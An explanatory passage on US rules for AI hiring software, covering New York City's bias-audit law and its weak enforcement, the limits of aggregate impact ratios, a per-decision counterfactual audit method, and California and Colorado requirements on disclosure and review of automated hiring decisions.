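Since July 2023, New York City has enforced the first American law on bias audits of hiring software. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor examine it every year, must publish the selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race, and must notify candidates. The law sets no threshold that the software must meet. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

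In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters retain enough discretion, and outsiders cannot check that decision. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

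Mobley would have learned little even from fully compliant audits, because they do not cover age or disability and an auditor may combine data from several employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women at one employer, and the reverse at another of the same size. The combined rate is 40 percent for both sexes, so the ratio shows no disparity. Barach (2026) points out in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* that a group ratio also cannot show a candidate whether her own rejection was unfair. Barach instead proposes rescoring each applicant with the signs of race, sex or age changed. On one public dataset, checking the 5 percent of decisions that this method ranked highest uncovered 55 percent of the people whom those signs had harmed.

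### California and Colorado

California's employment regulations have expressly covered discrimination through automated systems since October 2025, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years. That would help with the gaps in evidence that the Workday plaintiffs face. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will also require larger businesses to tell applicants before using automated technology for a hiring decision, and to explain on request how it reached the result. Applicants can opt out unless the employer offers an appeal to a person or, in some cases, shows that the tool works as intended and does not discriminate.

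The privacy regulations apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer falls outside them if someone who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Many participants in the Washington experiment would arguably have met that standard. They had the CVs and could choose any candidate, but they still reproduced the software's bias.

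From the end of June 2026, Colorado's original AI law would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. Lawmakers have since revised it, and the state is still writing the rules. An interim draft of 6 October 2026 covers disclosure, correction of data and reconsideration of decisions. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the draft, argues that employers should have to give the specific reason for a rejection. An applicant told only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to dispute. If she learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can show that the record is wrong or that the employer should have counted another job.

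Thornhill also wants employers to record at the time what the human reviewer considered. These proposals, which Colorado has not adopted, would give an individual applicant much better grounds for an appeal than New York's audits do.
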